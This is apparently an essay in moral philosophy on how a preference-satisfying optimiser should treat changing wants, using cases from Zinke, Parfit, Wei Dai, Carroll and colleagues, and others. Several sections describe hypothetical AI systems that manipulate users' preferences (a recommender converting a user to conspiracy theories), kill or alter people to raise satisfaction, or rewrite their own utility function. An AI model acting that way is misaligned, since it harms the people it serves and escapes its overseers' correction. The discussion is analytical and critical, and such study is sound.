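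Ann is a teenager who longs to be a pop star, but she has a terrible voice that no lessons will improve. A parent who wants her preferences to be satisfied would have to change them, perhaps by interesting her in painting, sport or punk music. Years later, Ann wants to honeymoon in the mountains and her fiancé wants to go to the sea. They can afford only one trip and insist on going together, so they can't both have what they want unless one of them changes their mind.

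The parent may have other reasons, since Ann will probably be unhappy if she keeps failing, and showing her a paintbrush is far from overwriting her mind. Still, Zinke can ask why a utilitarian should ever hold existing wants fixed. If satisfaction is what has value, it isn't obvious why Ann's current wants should take priority over others she could have.

One answer is that people have preferences about their preferences. If Ann wants nobody to interfere with her ambition, changing it frustrates that wish. Zinke replies that we should start with the highest-level preference, removing the wish for non-interference first and then the ambition. If Ann's preferences have no highest level, we should change them all at once. The exception is a want that refers to itself, such as the want that nobody interfere with this very want. Removing it would frustrate it, but Zinke points out that gains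 elsewhere may outweigh the loss.

This reply assumes that a want stops counting once the person no longer has it. Suppose that on Monday Ann wants nobody ever to change her ambition. We remove that wish on Tuesday and the ambition on Wednesday. By Wednesday she has no frustrated wants, but Monday's wish was about the whole future, and it hasn't come true. Making someone forget a promise we made to her doesn't fulfil it, and likewise, if Monday's wish still counts, removing it before the ambition doesn't satisfy it.

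### The preference adjustment machine

Zinke thinks another objection is more fundamental. She imagines a machine that deletes all of a person's unsatisfied preferences and then gives them the strongest possible preference for everything that is already the case. For example, if the number of fish in the Amazon is even, the person badly wants it to be even. Plugging everyone in would make total preference satisfaction as high as it can be for that number of people, so a utilitarian who doesn't mind where satisfaction comes from ought to do it. Zinke finds this conclusion hard to accept, and says the rest of her paper won't interest readers who don't.

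Putting everyone on a 0-to-1 scale doesn't help. Making wants stronger then gains nothing, but everyone plugged into the machine still scores 1. Forbidding the creation of new wants doesn't help either. Zinke says the machine seems just as objectionable if it can only alter the content of wants that people already have.

She concludes that preference utilitarianism needs an extra principle, such as satisfying people's actual preferences first and changing them only when they can't be satisfied. This would let us help Ann and keep everyone out of the machine. But it gives an ugly result in the hospital case, where Clara and Ben both need the only kidney. Their preferences conflict, just as the honeymooners' do, so under this principle the hospital would give Clara the kidney and make Ben content to die.

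Zinke questions where a principle that puts existing wants first could come from. The natural reasons for it are that people should decide for themselves what to want, or that someone whose wants we replace is no longer quite the same person. Neither reason counts in a theory on which only satisfaction matters. A utilitarian can object that tampering with minds is risky and often fails, but that objection doesn't apply to Zinke's machine, which works perfectly.

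### Parfit's addictive drug

In Parfit's version, someone injects you with a drug, and from then on you wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose. You will always have plenty of the drug. The desire isn't unpleasant unless you have to wait more than an hour, and the injection gives no pleasure. You would rather not be an addict, and the drug doesn't change that preference. Suppose this preference has a strength of 3 each day and the desire for the dose has a strength of 10. Every day then adds 7 to your total, and by this measure the drug has improved your life by more than 2,500 after a year.

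Parfit shows that leaving out every desire a person would rather not have excludes too much. Someone in agony strongly wants not to be in that state. She would also rather not have this want, because on his account she wouldn't be in pain if she didn't mind the sensation. If we ignored her want, we would have to say that her agony isn't bad for her. Parfit prefers to count only "global" preferences, which are about a whole life or about some part of it considered as a whole. On this view, the drug makes your life worse, because you would prefer a life without the addiction whether or not you had it.

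But global preferences don't protect anyone from Zinke's machine. Unlike the drug, which doesn't change your view of your life, the machine would give you a global preference for exactly the life you have.

Heathwood (2020), in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”*, doubts that Parfit's case is possible. If you intensely want an experience, know that you are having it and go on wanting it while it lasts, it's hard to see how it could fail to be pleasant, especially since Parfit explains pleasure in terms of wanting. If the drug is pleasant, being given it seems much like a friend giving you a taste for morning coffee. Heathwood compares the wish to be rid of it to the guilt that a strict religious upbringing can make people feel about harmless pleasures.

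Heathwood goes further with a case he calls the Brand-New Life. A billionaire offers to move you to a city you don't like, with friends and a career that don't interest you, and you would never see your family again. A "complacency pill" would gradually make you want all of this and stop missing your old life, so you would end up with many more satisfied desires. Heathwood would refuse the offer and doesn't think refusing is irrational, but he believes the new life would be better for him. As with the self-sacrificing father, he judges each life by the desires the person would have in it. If we judged both lives by your actual desires, whichever life you chose would turn out to be the better one, because choosing it would make its desires your actual ones.

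Heathwood can turn down a benefit for himself, but on his view an optimiser whose only aim is to benefit people should hand out the pills.

The forum post *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* reaches the opposite conclusion about a similar pill, which would make a man abandon his spouse, his friends and his work in philosophy to read about science all day. According to the post, it's good to satisfy the wants people have, but there is no value in creating a want in order to satisfy it. The post bases this on the rule that we should treat people as they would have us treat them. That rule gives existing wants the priority Zinke was looking for, but it's about respecting people and can't be derived from the value of satisfaction. The rule also has to specify whether the man's wishes before or after taking the pill count, since he would have us leave him alone beforehand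 but is glad afterwards that we didn't.

### Sour grapes

Hardship often changes people's wants to fit what they can get. In a 1982 chapter, *Sour grapes*, the philosopher Jon Elster used the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour to raise a problem for every kind of utilitarianism. If people tend to want only what they can get, their wants are a poor guide to what they should be able to get. A utilitarian would see no loss in keeping the fox away from the grapes, since he doesn't want them, even though he doesn't want them because he can't have them.

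Suppose an education ministry can open a girls' school in one of two districts, each with a hundred girls. Girls in the north are eager to go, and each would gain 0.8 units of preference satisfaction. In the south no girl has ever been to school and most have stopped wanting to, so each would gain 0.2. The totals are 80 and 20, so the north gets the school, and the southern girls lose out because they had less to begin with.

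The ministry could instead judge each outcome by the wants the girls would have in it. If the southern girls would come to love school, this method might favour them. But this is Heathwood's way of comparing lives, and it also favours the complacency pill.

Elster and Sen object to different things here. As LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains, Elster objects to a process, an unconscious reaction to the discomfort of wanting what one can't have. Sen argues that people in terrible conditions may learn to be pleased with little, so neither happiness nor utility can measure how well they are doing. Suppose a poor woman deliberately trains herself to be content with what she has. She hasn't undergone the process Elster describes, but Sen would still say she is badly off.

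The philosopher Martha Nussbaum goes beyond both. She argues in *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001) that some existing preferences are a bad basis for social policy. Her list of central human capabilities includes many things that people have often preferred to deny to women. An optimiser that follows her no longer takes people's existing wants as given.

### Wei Dai's three totals

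So far it has been unclear which wants go into the total when they change. The question arises even without a pill. Heathwood recounts an example that troubled Richard Brandt, in which a man wants rock music on his fiftieth birthday all his life, until his tastes change a week before it. Wei Dai asks the same question about a very capable machine that acts for a whole population. He compares three ways of scoring a world-history w, meaning a complete course of events:

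- U(w) adds up the utilities of everyone who exists at any time in w.
- U′(w) adds up the utilities of everyone who exists when the machine makes its decision.
- U″(w) adds up the utilities of everyone who existed at a fixed date, T₀.

Under U, the machine's choice affects whose utilities it will add. If ten people score 0.5 each, the total is 5. With ten people who like things exactly as they are, the total is 10. The machine could reach that total by killing everyone and starting again, or by persuading the existing people to be satisfied.

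The commenter Hal Finney thought persuasion might not be so bad, since people are probably hard to persuade and many traditions teach us to enjoy life as we find it. Wei Dai replied that if persuasion failed, the machine would alter people physically. He also imagined the machine building a cleverer one for advice, which would make the first machine satisfied with things as they are, after which both would shut down and leave humanity as it was.

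U′ removes the reward for replacing people, because newcomers don't count when the machine decides whether to create them. But the machine's aims now change as people are born and die. Suppose ten people are alive today, and each gets a utility of 1 from keeping a forest and 0 from a playing field. Twenty people who aren't born yet will want the opposite. Once they have grown up, the field will score 20 and the forest 10, so the machine will cut down the trees. Today's machine can foresee this, and the field is worth nothing to the ten people it now serves. It can prevent the loss by rewriting itself to replace U′ with U″, which counts only those ten people forever.

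Another commenter, Mitchell Porter, objected that only a badly programmed machine would do this, because "its current utility function" is ambiguous when the function depends on time. He has a point, since we could tell the machine to value each year by the wishes of the people alive that year. It would then plan to keep the forest until the newcomers outnumbered the others, and would have no reason to rewrite itself. But, as with U, it could raise the totals for later years by influencing who is alive then and what they want.

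U″ is at least stable, but it gives whoever is alive on some arbitrary date control over the whole future. Some commenters accepted this, one arguing that many living people care about those who come after them. That helps future people only as far as the living happen to be kind, and not at all if the optimiser has deleted everyone's preferences about other people's lives, as Dworkin's restriction would require.

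People alive at T₀ can also lose out if the machine holds them to what they wanted then. The blogger niplav (2023) argues that an optimiser that counts only existing preferences has to stabilise them, because someone with a consistent preference usually has a reason to keep it. A person who wants the forest to survive will protect it better if she keeps wanting that. Stabilising preferences leaves no room for moral growth, though niplav doubts that human preferences are consistent enough for this to matter much in practice. Societies change too, and *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that a system tied to its users' past preferences will fit them less and less.

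### Attempts at repair

Stuart Armstrong, in the same discussion, suggested that the machine count how far an action satisfies people's present wants and ignore how it changes those wants. When deciding whether to industrialise an isolated tribe, it would go by what the tribe wants now. If it went ahead, its later decisions would follow whatever the industrialised tribe wanted. It would also count each death as a large loss, so that it wouldn't simply kill people who were hard to please.

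A commenter called arbimote asked about a woman the machine could save only by freezing her body. She would have no wants while frozen, so the machine could then disregard her. Justin Shovelain asked what would stop the machine from rewriting itself at once to serve only people's present wants. Nothing would, because those wants count in favour of the rewrite, just as the ten forest lovers' wants did. Armstrong agreed that the proposal didn't work as he had hoped.

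A stricter ban on killing doesn't solve the problem. Another commenter wanted the machine to compare options first by how much killing they involved, and to use preferences only to break ties. But then any difference in the chance of a death, however small, would outweigh all preferences, whereas people drive to the shops for convenience even though driving might kill someone.

An optimiser that counted everyone who could possibly exist, which might seem fairer, would create as many beings as it could that strongly prefer to exist. niplav imagines selecting embryos for a strong preference for having been born, although someone may be very glad to exist without being happy. The being that most strongly prefers to exist might not resemble a human, and niplav suggests it could be an intricate web of diamond the size of a bacterium. Even existing wants could cause trouble if somebody wanted there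 to be as many copies of that same want as possible, because an optimiser that also counted the copies would end up filling the universe with them.

### AI systems that influence their users

Wei Dai's machine is imaginary, but existing systems affect what people feel and want. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which changing what people saw changed the emotions they expressed. It also cites a study in which people who stopped using Facebook before the 2018 American election became less polarised and reported greater well-being.

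*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models such cases formally. In standard models of reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, a fixed reward function scores the system's actions. In the paper's model, the reward depends on the user's preferences, beliefs, emotions and other aspects of her state of mind, which the system's actions can change.

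In the simplest example, a recommender system can turn a user called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob would now rate the first conspiracy video −100, but once converted he would rate each further one +100. If the system adds up his ratings as they occur, the total is zero after two videos and positive from the third onwards, so a system that plans at least three steps ahead will convert him.

Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for cases with two possible states of mind and a one-way change between them, where actions have predictable results. If the best long-run average reward after the change is higher than any the system could get without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will make the change, because the gains at every later step eventually outweigh the one-time loss. For example, if converting a user loses 200 units of reward and each later day brings 1 more unit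 than it otherwise would, the gains make up for the loss after 200 days.

Planning less far ahead doesn't reliably solve the problem. Clickbait gets a good reaction immediately but makes users lose trust later, so a system that plans only one step ahead will always choose it.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight aims that a designer might give the system, and find a drawback in each:

| What the system tries to maximise | Drawback |
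|---|---|
| The user's approval at each moment | It pays to make her easier to please |
| Her approval at the end | Any influence is fine if she approves afterwards |
| Approval by her initial wants | She may be stuck with them, or miserable later |
| Approval by the wants she would have had without the system | It can't help her improve on those wants, and may still push her away from them |
| Her approval at each moment, provided her wants develop as they would have without the system | There may be little the system can do |
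| Her approval of the next step only | Clickbait |
| Approval by one privileged set of wants | Somebody has to choose the set |
| An option no worse than inaction by any wants she could come to have | Often only inaction qualifies |

The third aim resembles Armstrong's repair, and a story that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit shows how it can go wrong. Above all, Derek wants to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy, but he will hate it if he becomes one. A system that follows his initial wants will push him into poetry and keep him there however much he comes to dislike it, so it will change what he wants without aiming to.

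Under the fourth aim, which sounds more respectful, the system shouldn't warn a user who mistakes the complacency pill for a sweet and is about to swallow it. Without the system he would take the pill, so the wants to satisfy are the ones it would give him, and a warning would go against those.

Carroll and colleagues themselves proposed the last aim in the table. Kanwal and Tran criticise it for being so cautious that it would often recommend doing nothing. Inaction always passes the test, but the system must choose a better option if all the possible wants agree on one. But people whose wants can change a lot will seldom have such an option. Bob's present and future selves disagree completely, so the system must leave him alone.

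Leaving Bob alone seems right when the videos are about conspiracies. But Carroll and colleagues note that the influence can look welcome in a different story with the same numbers. Suppose the videos teach mathematics, which Bob loathes at first and later loves. The rewards are still −100 and then +100, so no rule based only on those numbers can support showing him the mathematics videos but not the conspiracy videos.

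Kanwal and Tran accept that AI systems will influence what people want, and propose limits on how. A system would try to improve people's well-being without creating too much conflict among a person's urges, goals and deeper values, or leaving the person too dissatisfied with how things went. Zinke's machine would meet both conditions, because everyone plugged into it has perfectly harmonious wants and no regrets. A further limit they propose, on how far a system may shift someone's preferences or beliefs, could rule the machine out. But a limit on the size of the shift also treats the mathematics and the conspiracies alike, unless somebody decides that one kind of change should be allowed to go further.

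Users can also limit how far a platform shifts their opinions. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) simulates people whose opinions drift as they click on recommendations. The platform did best when a user never changed how she clicked, but she could then end up worse off than if she had got nothing from it. A user who clicked less to keep her drift within a limit avoided that loss. However, the model measures drift from each user's "innate opinion", which real people may not have.

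### Wanting people to have certain wants

An optimiser whose score depends on what people want, and not only on whether they get it, can distinguish the mathematics from the conspiracies. Suppose that, like the optimiser that chose lectures over a swimming pool for Ben and Cara, it measures each person's satisfaction from 0 to 1 and adds 0.5 if they want to be smarter. Clara wants to be smarter and her satisfaction is 0.7, so she contributes 1.2. In Zinke's machine her satisfaction would be 1, but she would no longer want to be smarter. Her contribution would fall to 1, so the optimiser keeps her out.

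With a bonus of only 0.2, Clara would contribute 0.9 outside the machine and 1 inside it, so the optimiser would plug her in. If satisfaction had no upper limit, a machine that created strong enough wants could outweigh any fixed bonus.

Even a large bonus only gives the optimiser a reason to refuse this particular machine. Someone could build another that leaves Clara's wish to be smarter in place and changes all her other wants to match the world. If she never gets smarter, she might score 0.9 for satisfaction, or 1.4 with the bonus, which the optimiser prefers to her present life. To turn down every such machine, it would have to care about more than one want, or about how people come by their wants.

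The bonus also gives the optimiser a reason to disturb people who are content. Otto is a fisherman who likes his quiet life, which satisfies him to a degree of 0.9, and he has no wish to be smarter. If the optimiser gave him that wish but no means of fulfilling it, his satisfaction would fall to 0.6. An optimiser that only adds up satisfaction would leave him alone, but the one with the bonus would make him discontented, because 0.6 plus the bonus comes to 1.1.

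That seems wrong for Otto and much less wrong for the southern girls, who have stopped wanting to go to school. An optimiser that revived their wish before it could offer them a school would make them less satisfied too, but they might then demand one. A commenter on Wei Dai's post observed that there are far more books on resisting temptation than on being happy to be fat or poor, which suggests that people don't usually want to adapt to whatever they have. The girls might well say the same if asked. Otto might say he has thought about it and likes fishing. The bonus is 0.5 in both cases, because it depends on what people want and not on how they came to want it.

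## Who may judge which wants are better

To treat Otto the fisherman differently from the southern girls, the optimiser needs a standard for comparing wants. We can test possible standards on Otto, who doesn't want to be smarter. Suppose the optimiser could pay for classes in his village, and that because of them he would come to want to be smarter and would spend his days studying instead of fishing. Whether that would be an improvement depends on who gets to judge.

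### Comparing whole lives

Otto would rather fish than study, but he is judging both lives by the wants he has now. A fairer comparison might pair each life with the wants that go with it, so that he chooses between being a fisherman who likes fishing and being a student who wants to be smarter. Preferences between such pairs are called extended preferences. Harsanyi's impartial observer already relies on them when she compares being a satisfied Clara with being a satisfied Ben. If everyone ranked the pairs in the same way, the optimiser could rank wants without relying on its own taste.

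People with the same ordinary preferences can have different extended preferences, which rank combinations of tastes and circumstances. Voorhoeve, in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, describes two gourmands who enjoy exactly the same dishes, but only one would happily swap his taste for fine food for a taste for music. Conversely, two hedonists may disagree about every dinner and concert because one enjoys only food and the other only music, yet have the same extended preferences, since both rank these combinations by pleasure.

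It may seem senseless to prefer being somebody else. Adler (2014), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, imagines asking Sue Dean, who was born in 1980, to compare being Cleopatra with being Shakespeare. Sue couldn't have been born in the first century BC, so if she tries to put herself in Cleopatra's place, as Harsanyi recommends, she is comparing impossible situations. Adler also points out that she might prefer one life to another for the wrong kind of reason. Someone completely impartial might not care whether she had $20,000 or $100,000 in the same society, but the richer person is presumably better off. Likewise, someone might prefer being Otto the student because educated villagers vote more wisely, which has little to do with what is good for Otto.

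Adler proposes replacing empathy with sympathy. To compare two outcomes for Cleopatra, Sue asks which she would prefer if she cared only about Cleopatra. She can't care only about Cleopatra and only about Shakespeare at the same time, so to compare the two of them she judges which is better off. Adler holds everyone's tastes fixed in these comparisons, but we could extend the idea to Otto by asking whether someone who cared only about him would prefer him to want to be smarter. The answer would depend on what that person thought was good for Otto. Ruth would probably say yes, and his fishing partner might say no.

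Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, object that a judgement about who is better off is a belief, not a preference, so it can't help someone who wants to base well-being on preferences alone. They also think a person can coherently prefer to be somebody else. They cite the philosopher John Perry's story of a shopper who knows that someone in the supermarket is spilling sugar, and then realises that he is the one spilling it. He learns which person he is, and people can have preferences about that as well as beliefs. Sue can prefer Shakespeare's place to Cleopatra's while knowing that she will have neither, just as a sick person can prefer to be well while knowing that she won't recover.

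### When people rank lives differently

Harsanyi thought that fully informed people would all have the same extended preferences. One person may prefer a life of adventure with a taste for adventure, while another prefers a quiet life with a taste for quiet. Harsanyi attributed this disagreement to the different causes that had shaped the two people, and argued that it would disappear if the description of each life included those causes.

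Greaves and Lederman answer with an example from John Broome. Olga values scholarship above money, and Neil does the reverse. Their upbringings may explain the difference, but Olga still prefers an academic's life, including the upbringing that leads people to want it, and Neil likewise still prefers a banker's.

If people disagree like this, an optimiser that respects everyone's preferences can run into a contradiction. Olga may think so little of a banker's wants that, if she had to have them, she would rather frustrate them by being an academic than satisfy them by being a banker. She then ranks Neil's possible careers in the opposite order to Neil. Suppose also that each of them would be slightly more successful in the career the other prefers. Both agree that if one must be a banker, it is better to be Olga, and if one must be an academic, it is better to be Neil. Accept what they agree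 on, and accept each person's ranking of their own two careers, and we get a circle, with ≻ for "is better off than":

Olga the academic ≻ Olga the banker ≻ Neil the banker ≻ Neil the academic ≻ Olga the academic

Greaves and Lederman turn this problem into a trilemma. If people may rank lives by whatever values they have, the circle shows that extended preferences can conflict with the basic idea that a life goes better for someone when she gets what she prefers. Harsanyi wanted to rule out such cases by requiring everyone to accept each person's ranking of her own possible lives. He compared this requirement to economists' respect for consumers' choices. But respecting someone's choice doesn't require sharing the preference behind it. Quinn can think Petra should order whatever she likes and still prefer being Petra and eating fish to being Petra and eating meat.

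Another option is to say that one life is at least as good as another only if all fully informed and rational people rank it at least as high. This restores respect for each person's own ranking, but if two such people disagree about which life is better, there is no fact about which is better. In a population the size of a country, somebody will disagree about almost everything. If even one rational person thinks education makes a life worse, a life with more education is neither better than nor as good as an otherwise identical life with less. The optimiser would then have no guidance about Otto.

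The remaining option is to count people as rational only if their preferences exactly match the facts about which lives are better, which guarantees that all rational people agree. But this makes the account circular, because one life is better than another if rational people prefer it, and people are rational only if they prefer the better life. Greaves and Lederman compare this to explaining why 1 + 1 = 2 by saying that rational people believe it, and then defining rational people as those with correct beliefs about mathematics.

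They are mainly concerned with comparing different people, but they note that we can treat one person before and after a deep change of preferences as two individuals. The trilemma therefore also applies to Otto the fisherman and Otto the student. They suggest, as one alternative, comparing people by how high their situation stands in their own rankings. The fisherman would then be better off if fishing is near the top of his ranking and studying is halfway down the student's. But this method again measures only satisfaction, so it favours wants that are easy to satisfy.

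The optimiser could also follow the majority, treating Otto's new wants as better if most people would rather be Otto the student. But Otto's contentment would then count for less just because few other people would like to be him.

### What Otto would want if he knew more

A better-informed Otto might be a better judge than his neighbours. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed a way to find out what such a person would want. The person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind. Brandt called this process cognitive psychotherapy, and he counted a desire as rational if it survived. He wanted the process to rely on facts alone, with nobody praising or criticising the desires. Suppose Otto dislikes the idea of learning because a teacher humiliated him when he was a boy, and he assumes that all teachers are like that. Brandt's process might remove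 the dislike.

Harsanyi similarly replaced people's actual preferences with their "true" ones, which are those they would have if they knew the facts, reasoned carefully and were in a good state of mind for making rational choices. The philosopher Richard Arneson, whose view Voorhoeve discusses, compares this idea of a good life to an empty basket that people fill according to their own considered values.

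These tests work well when somebody has made a mistake, as the man with pneumonia did when he asked for the wrong drug. But Otto might know exactly what the classes are like and still prefer his boat.

Whether information could change Otto's mind more deeply depends on what the idealisation is allowed to change. Some theorists require it to preserve a person's fundamental values, so if quiet is one of them, Otto will go on valuing it. Others let those values change, and the result may then depend on details such as whether he first imagines finally understanding the tides or failing an exam. Someone who bases well-being on preferences can't settle the matter by adding that a rational person must see the value of learning. As Greaves and Lederman point out, the account would then rely on a prior view about what is good for people.

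Wanting to be smarter also creates a special difficulty, because the ideal Otto, who knows everything relevant and reasons perfectly, is already far smarter than the real one. He doesn't need that desire, and he may be as biased towards intelligence as any graduate. Peter Railton suggested in 1986 that we ask what the ideal person would want his actual self to want. The ideal Otto might then recommend curiosity. He might also see that someone with the real Otto's temperament would be miserable in the classes, and hope that he kept fishing.

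In "Dispositional Theories of Value" (1989), David Lewis held that to value something is to desire to desire it. On this view, an addict who craves a drug but wishes he didn't crave it doesn't value the drug. Something is a value, for Lewis, if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions, which means having imagined it as fully as possible. So even though Otto has no interest in being smarter now, it is a value for him if he would want to want it after imagining it that fully.

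This is close to what the optimiser needs to know, since it concerns whether Otto would approve of the want itself. But Lewis's definition is about what "we" would value, and he accepted that people might differ. If Ruth would want to want to be smarter and Otto wouldn't, the definition gives the optimiser no reason to side with Ruth.

Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the plan to which Mennen applied Harsanyi's theorem, is the most ambitious proposal of this kind. It begins with Fred, who asks for box A because he doesn't know that the diamond he wants is in box B. It then considers changes to people's characters as well as their beliefs. A machine would predict what people would wish if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. It would act only where those wishes agreed.

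The machine would therefore take into account which wants people wish they had. If Otto wished he were more curious, that would influence the prediction. But he is content with the wants he has, so if the predicted Otto is a keen student, the other conditions must have made him one. One of these, having grown up further together, is a kind of education. People who grow up together influence one another's values, so including this condition assumes that such influence tends to improve their values.

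The predictions may also depend on the order of the improvements. If Otto learns more first, he may then want to become a different sort of person than he would have wanted to before. Yudkowsky answers that people's wishes should also determine how the machine extrapolates, which gives Otto's present self some say in the method.

Yudkowsky also added safeguards. It should take less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, and the machine should be cautious when the predicted wishes vary widely or are very far from anything the present person would recognise. With these safeguards, the machine would probably leave Otto alone unless almost everybody's extrapolated wishes, perhaps including his, favoured the classes.

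### Otto's verdict before and after

Asking Otto himself seems less presumptuous, but the classes would change his verdict. Voorhoeve illustrates the problem with Paul, a struggling artist who could go to business school and become a successful banker with a banker's values. He scores each combination of career and values from 0 to 1, according to the risks Paul would take to get it. Paul's present life scores 0.8 and the banker's life 0.3 by his values as an artist, but the banker's life scores 1 by the values he would have as a banker.

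If we judge each life by the values Paul has while living it, business school raises his score from 0.8 to 1, but this ignores how much he cares about remaining someone who loves art. Voorhoeve thinks such concerns are central to most people's lives. Being committed to a friend or a cause includes wanting to keep caring about them, so someone indifferent to his own values would have no such commitments.

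If we judge both lives by Paul's present values instead, business school lowers his score from 0.8 to 0.3. But if he goes anyway and becomes a banker, those earlier values imply that turning him back into an artist would benefit him, even if he strongly disliked the idea by then. Averaging his values over time has a similar drawback. If he spends 30 years as an artist and ten as a banker, evening classes in art appreciation will count as good for him even when he sees no value in them.

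Not every new taste causes this trouble. If a woman who cares only about pleasure switches from fish to steak, we can compare the dinners by the pleasure they give her, because her deeper standard hasn't changed. If all Otto ever wants is to be content, the optimiser can compare how content he would be with and without the classes. The problem arises if the classes would make him look back on mere contentment as a waste of time.

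Krister Bykvist discusses choices like this in "Prudence for Changing Selves" (2006). He imagines someone who will prefer to be single if she marries and prefer to be married if she stays single. He argues that she should compare how she would feel about each life while leading it, and ignore how she would feel about it if she led the other. So if she would be mildly disappointed with marriage and bitterly disappointed with being single, she should marry, even though she will wish she hadn't.

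Richard Pettigrew also gives weight to present values. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), he treats a person's past, present and future selves somewhat like the members of a group. He argues that the person should choose by a weighted average of these selves' utilities, and he leaves her considerable freedom in setting the weights. The problem of finding a common scale arises again, now between different stages of one life.

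To see how these approaches deal with Otto, suppose the optimiser has another option, an intensive course that trains its students to adore the course. We can score the options on a common scale:

| | By Otto's present wants | By the wants he would then have |
|---|---|---|
| He keeps fishing | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| He takes ordinary classes | 0.4 | 0.95 |
| He takes the intensive course | 0.1 | 1 |

If only Otto's present wants count, the optimiser leaves him alone. If it uses the wants he would have in each life, as Bykvist recommends for a person choosing for herself, it picks the intensive course. A weighted average of the two never selects the ordinary classes. Let a be the weight on Otto's present wants and 1 − a the weight on his later ones. Fishing scores 0.9, the intensive course scores 1 − 0.9a, and the ordinary classes score 0.95 − 0.55a. The intensive course scores highest if a is less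 than one ninth, and fishing scores highest if a is more.

The intensive course does well because it produces the approval the optimiser judges it by. Zinke's preference adjustment machine would pass the same test, since everyone plugged into it would be delighted. If a course would make all its students adore it whether or not it did them any good, their approval is no evidence that it did. Approval of the ordinary classes is better evidence if students can judge them freely and some go back to fishing. But the students who stay have changed too, so even their approval isn't neutral.

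We could require Otto to approve of a change both before and after it happens. That would protect him from the two courses, but it would also rule out almost every change that people come to welcome only later. Voorhoeve suggests disregarding changes that result from coercion, oppression, unduly limited circumstances or interference with a person's ability to think. This excludes the intensive course. It also gives the optimiser a reason to doubt the southern girls' lack of interest in school, though that reason doesn't apply in Otto's case. The optimiser would still have to decide which influences undermine people's thinking and which circumstances are too limited.

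Voorhoeve concludes that no measure based on preferences can fully respect people's views of their own good when those views change. He suggests judging lives by a list of goods that people with different values recognise, such as being healthy, succeeding in one's main endeavours and developing one's abilities. The list would include whatever people need to keep or develop the values they want to have. An optimiser that followed it might open the classes, protect the fishery and leave the choice to Otto. But someone has to draw up the list, and the weights given to its goods won't match everybody's.

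### The optimiser as teacher

The optimiser could instead rely openly on its own values, and want Otto to want to be smarter because it thinks curiosity is good. Otto could then complain, as Ben and Cara could about the lectures, that the optimiser is imposing its will on him. He would be accusing it of paternalism, that is, of interfering with him for his own good without his consent.

A common defence is that parents and teachers shape people's wants all the time, and few of us think they shouldn't. Parents can't avoid influencing what a newborn comes to want, because even neglect would affect it. She has no opinion about learning, so they have to rely on values that aren't yet hers.

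Joel Feinberg argued in "The Child's Right to an Open Future" (1980) that parents should keep a child's options open until she can choose for herself. This supports teaching her to read, since reading gives her far more choices and still leaves her free to become a fisherman. His argument gives the optimiser much less reason to change Otto, who has already chosen. At most, it's a reason to make classes available if he wants them.

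Adults sometimes take on new values deliberately. Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) describes someone who takes a music class because she senses something in classical music that she can't yet appreciate. She will fully understand her reasons only once the class has succeeded. Otto has no such inkling about learning. If he did, the optimiser could help him without imposing anything, and the same may be true of the southern girls who once hoped to go to school.

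The optimiser might claim to know better than Otto because it has consulted people who have tried both lives. John Stuart Mill proposed a test like this in *Utilitarianism* (1861), where he ranked pleasures by the preferences of people who had experienced both. People who have fished and studied know things that Otto doesn't, but studying has also shaped their tastes. The optimiser should therefore listen to those who went back to fishing as well as those who stayed at college.

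A child has parents, teachers and friends, who usually want different things for her, so no one person's values completely determine hers. When a single optimiser shapes a whole population, there are no such competing influences, so if it is wrong about curiosity, there may be nobody left inclined to point this out.

### How people choose for others

Economists have studied what people do when they can act on their opinions about other people's choices. Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2021), in *What Motivates Paternalism?*, ran an experiment in Cologne with 303 participants whom they called choice architects. Each architect decided which payments would be available to another participant, the chooser. On one menu, for example, the options were:

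- nothing today and €15 in six months
- €3 today and €10 in six months
- €5 today and €1 in six months

The architects could remove any of the three options, as long as they left at least one. They could also express disapproval of an option without removing it, by advising the chooser against it. Their decisions about the chooser didn't affect their own pay. Removing an option couldn't spare the chooser any temptation, because choosers ranked all three options without knowing which were available, and then received the highest-ranked one that was.

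The architects removed the least patient option 33% of the time, the middle one 12% of the time and the most patient one 5% of the time. About 45% consistently enforced a minimum level of patience, and 38% never removed an option. When architects restricted a menu, in 65% of cases they said the shorter menu was better for the chooser, and in about a quarter they said it was worse.

The architects seem to have disapproved of impatience in general, not only of giving in to immediate rewards. When the experimenters delayed every payment by a week, they restricted choices at least as much as before. Some architects added messages such as "Patience is a virtue."

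The study also tested whether people project their own preferences onto others. Ambuehl and colleagues had measured the architects' own patience online several days earlier, and they found that the more patient architects were stricter. Among architects who removed options, the most patient let choosers take about €1 less on the day than the least patient did, when the most that any menu offered on the day was between €4 and €6. The less patient architects might instead have been stricter if they regretted their own impatience and wanted to protect others from the same mistake.

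The architects who never removed an option had opinions similar to those of the architects who did. When the experimenters made everyone pick a single option for the chooser, the more patient people picked more patient options, and including those who never intervened hardly changed the result. So people can judge that somebody has the wrong preference without being willing to override it.

Many architects also misjudged what choosers would do. The least patient architects expected choosers to take about €1.30 more on the day than the most patient expected. Because patient architects overestimated how patient others were, they were more likely to underestimate how many people their limits would affect. Among architects who intervened, 29.5% of the most patient quarter underestimated this number, compared with 9% of the least patient quarter.

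This is a warning for an optimiser that relies on its own values, at least if it resembles these architects. They tended to want for others what they wanted for themselves, and to overestimate how much others already wanted it. The experiment can't show whether they thought that choosers shared their ideals or that their own ideals were correct. It also concerned what choosers received, not what they wanted, since removing the €5 option makes a chooser wait without making him more patient.

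The architects gave some weight to how choosers felt about their own preferences. In some rounds they learned whether a chooser described himself as patient or impatient, and whether he was happy with that or often regretted his decisions. They let impatient choosers who were happy with their impatience take about €0.31 more on the day than those with regrets. This approach would favour someone like Otto.

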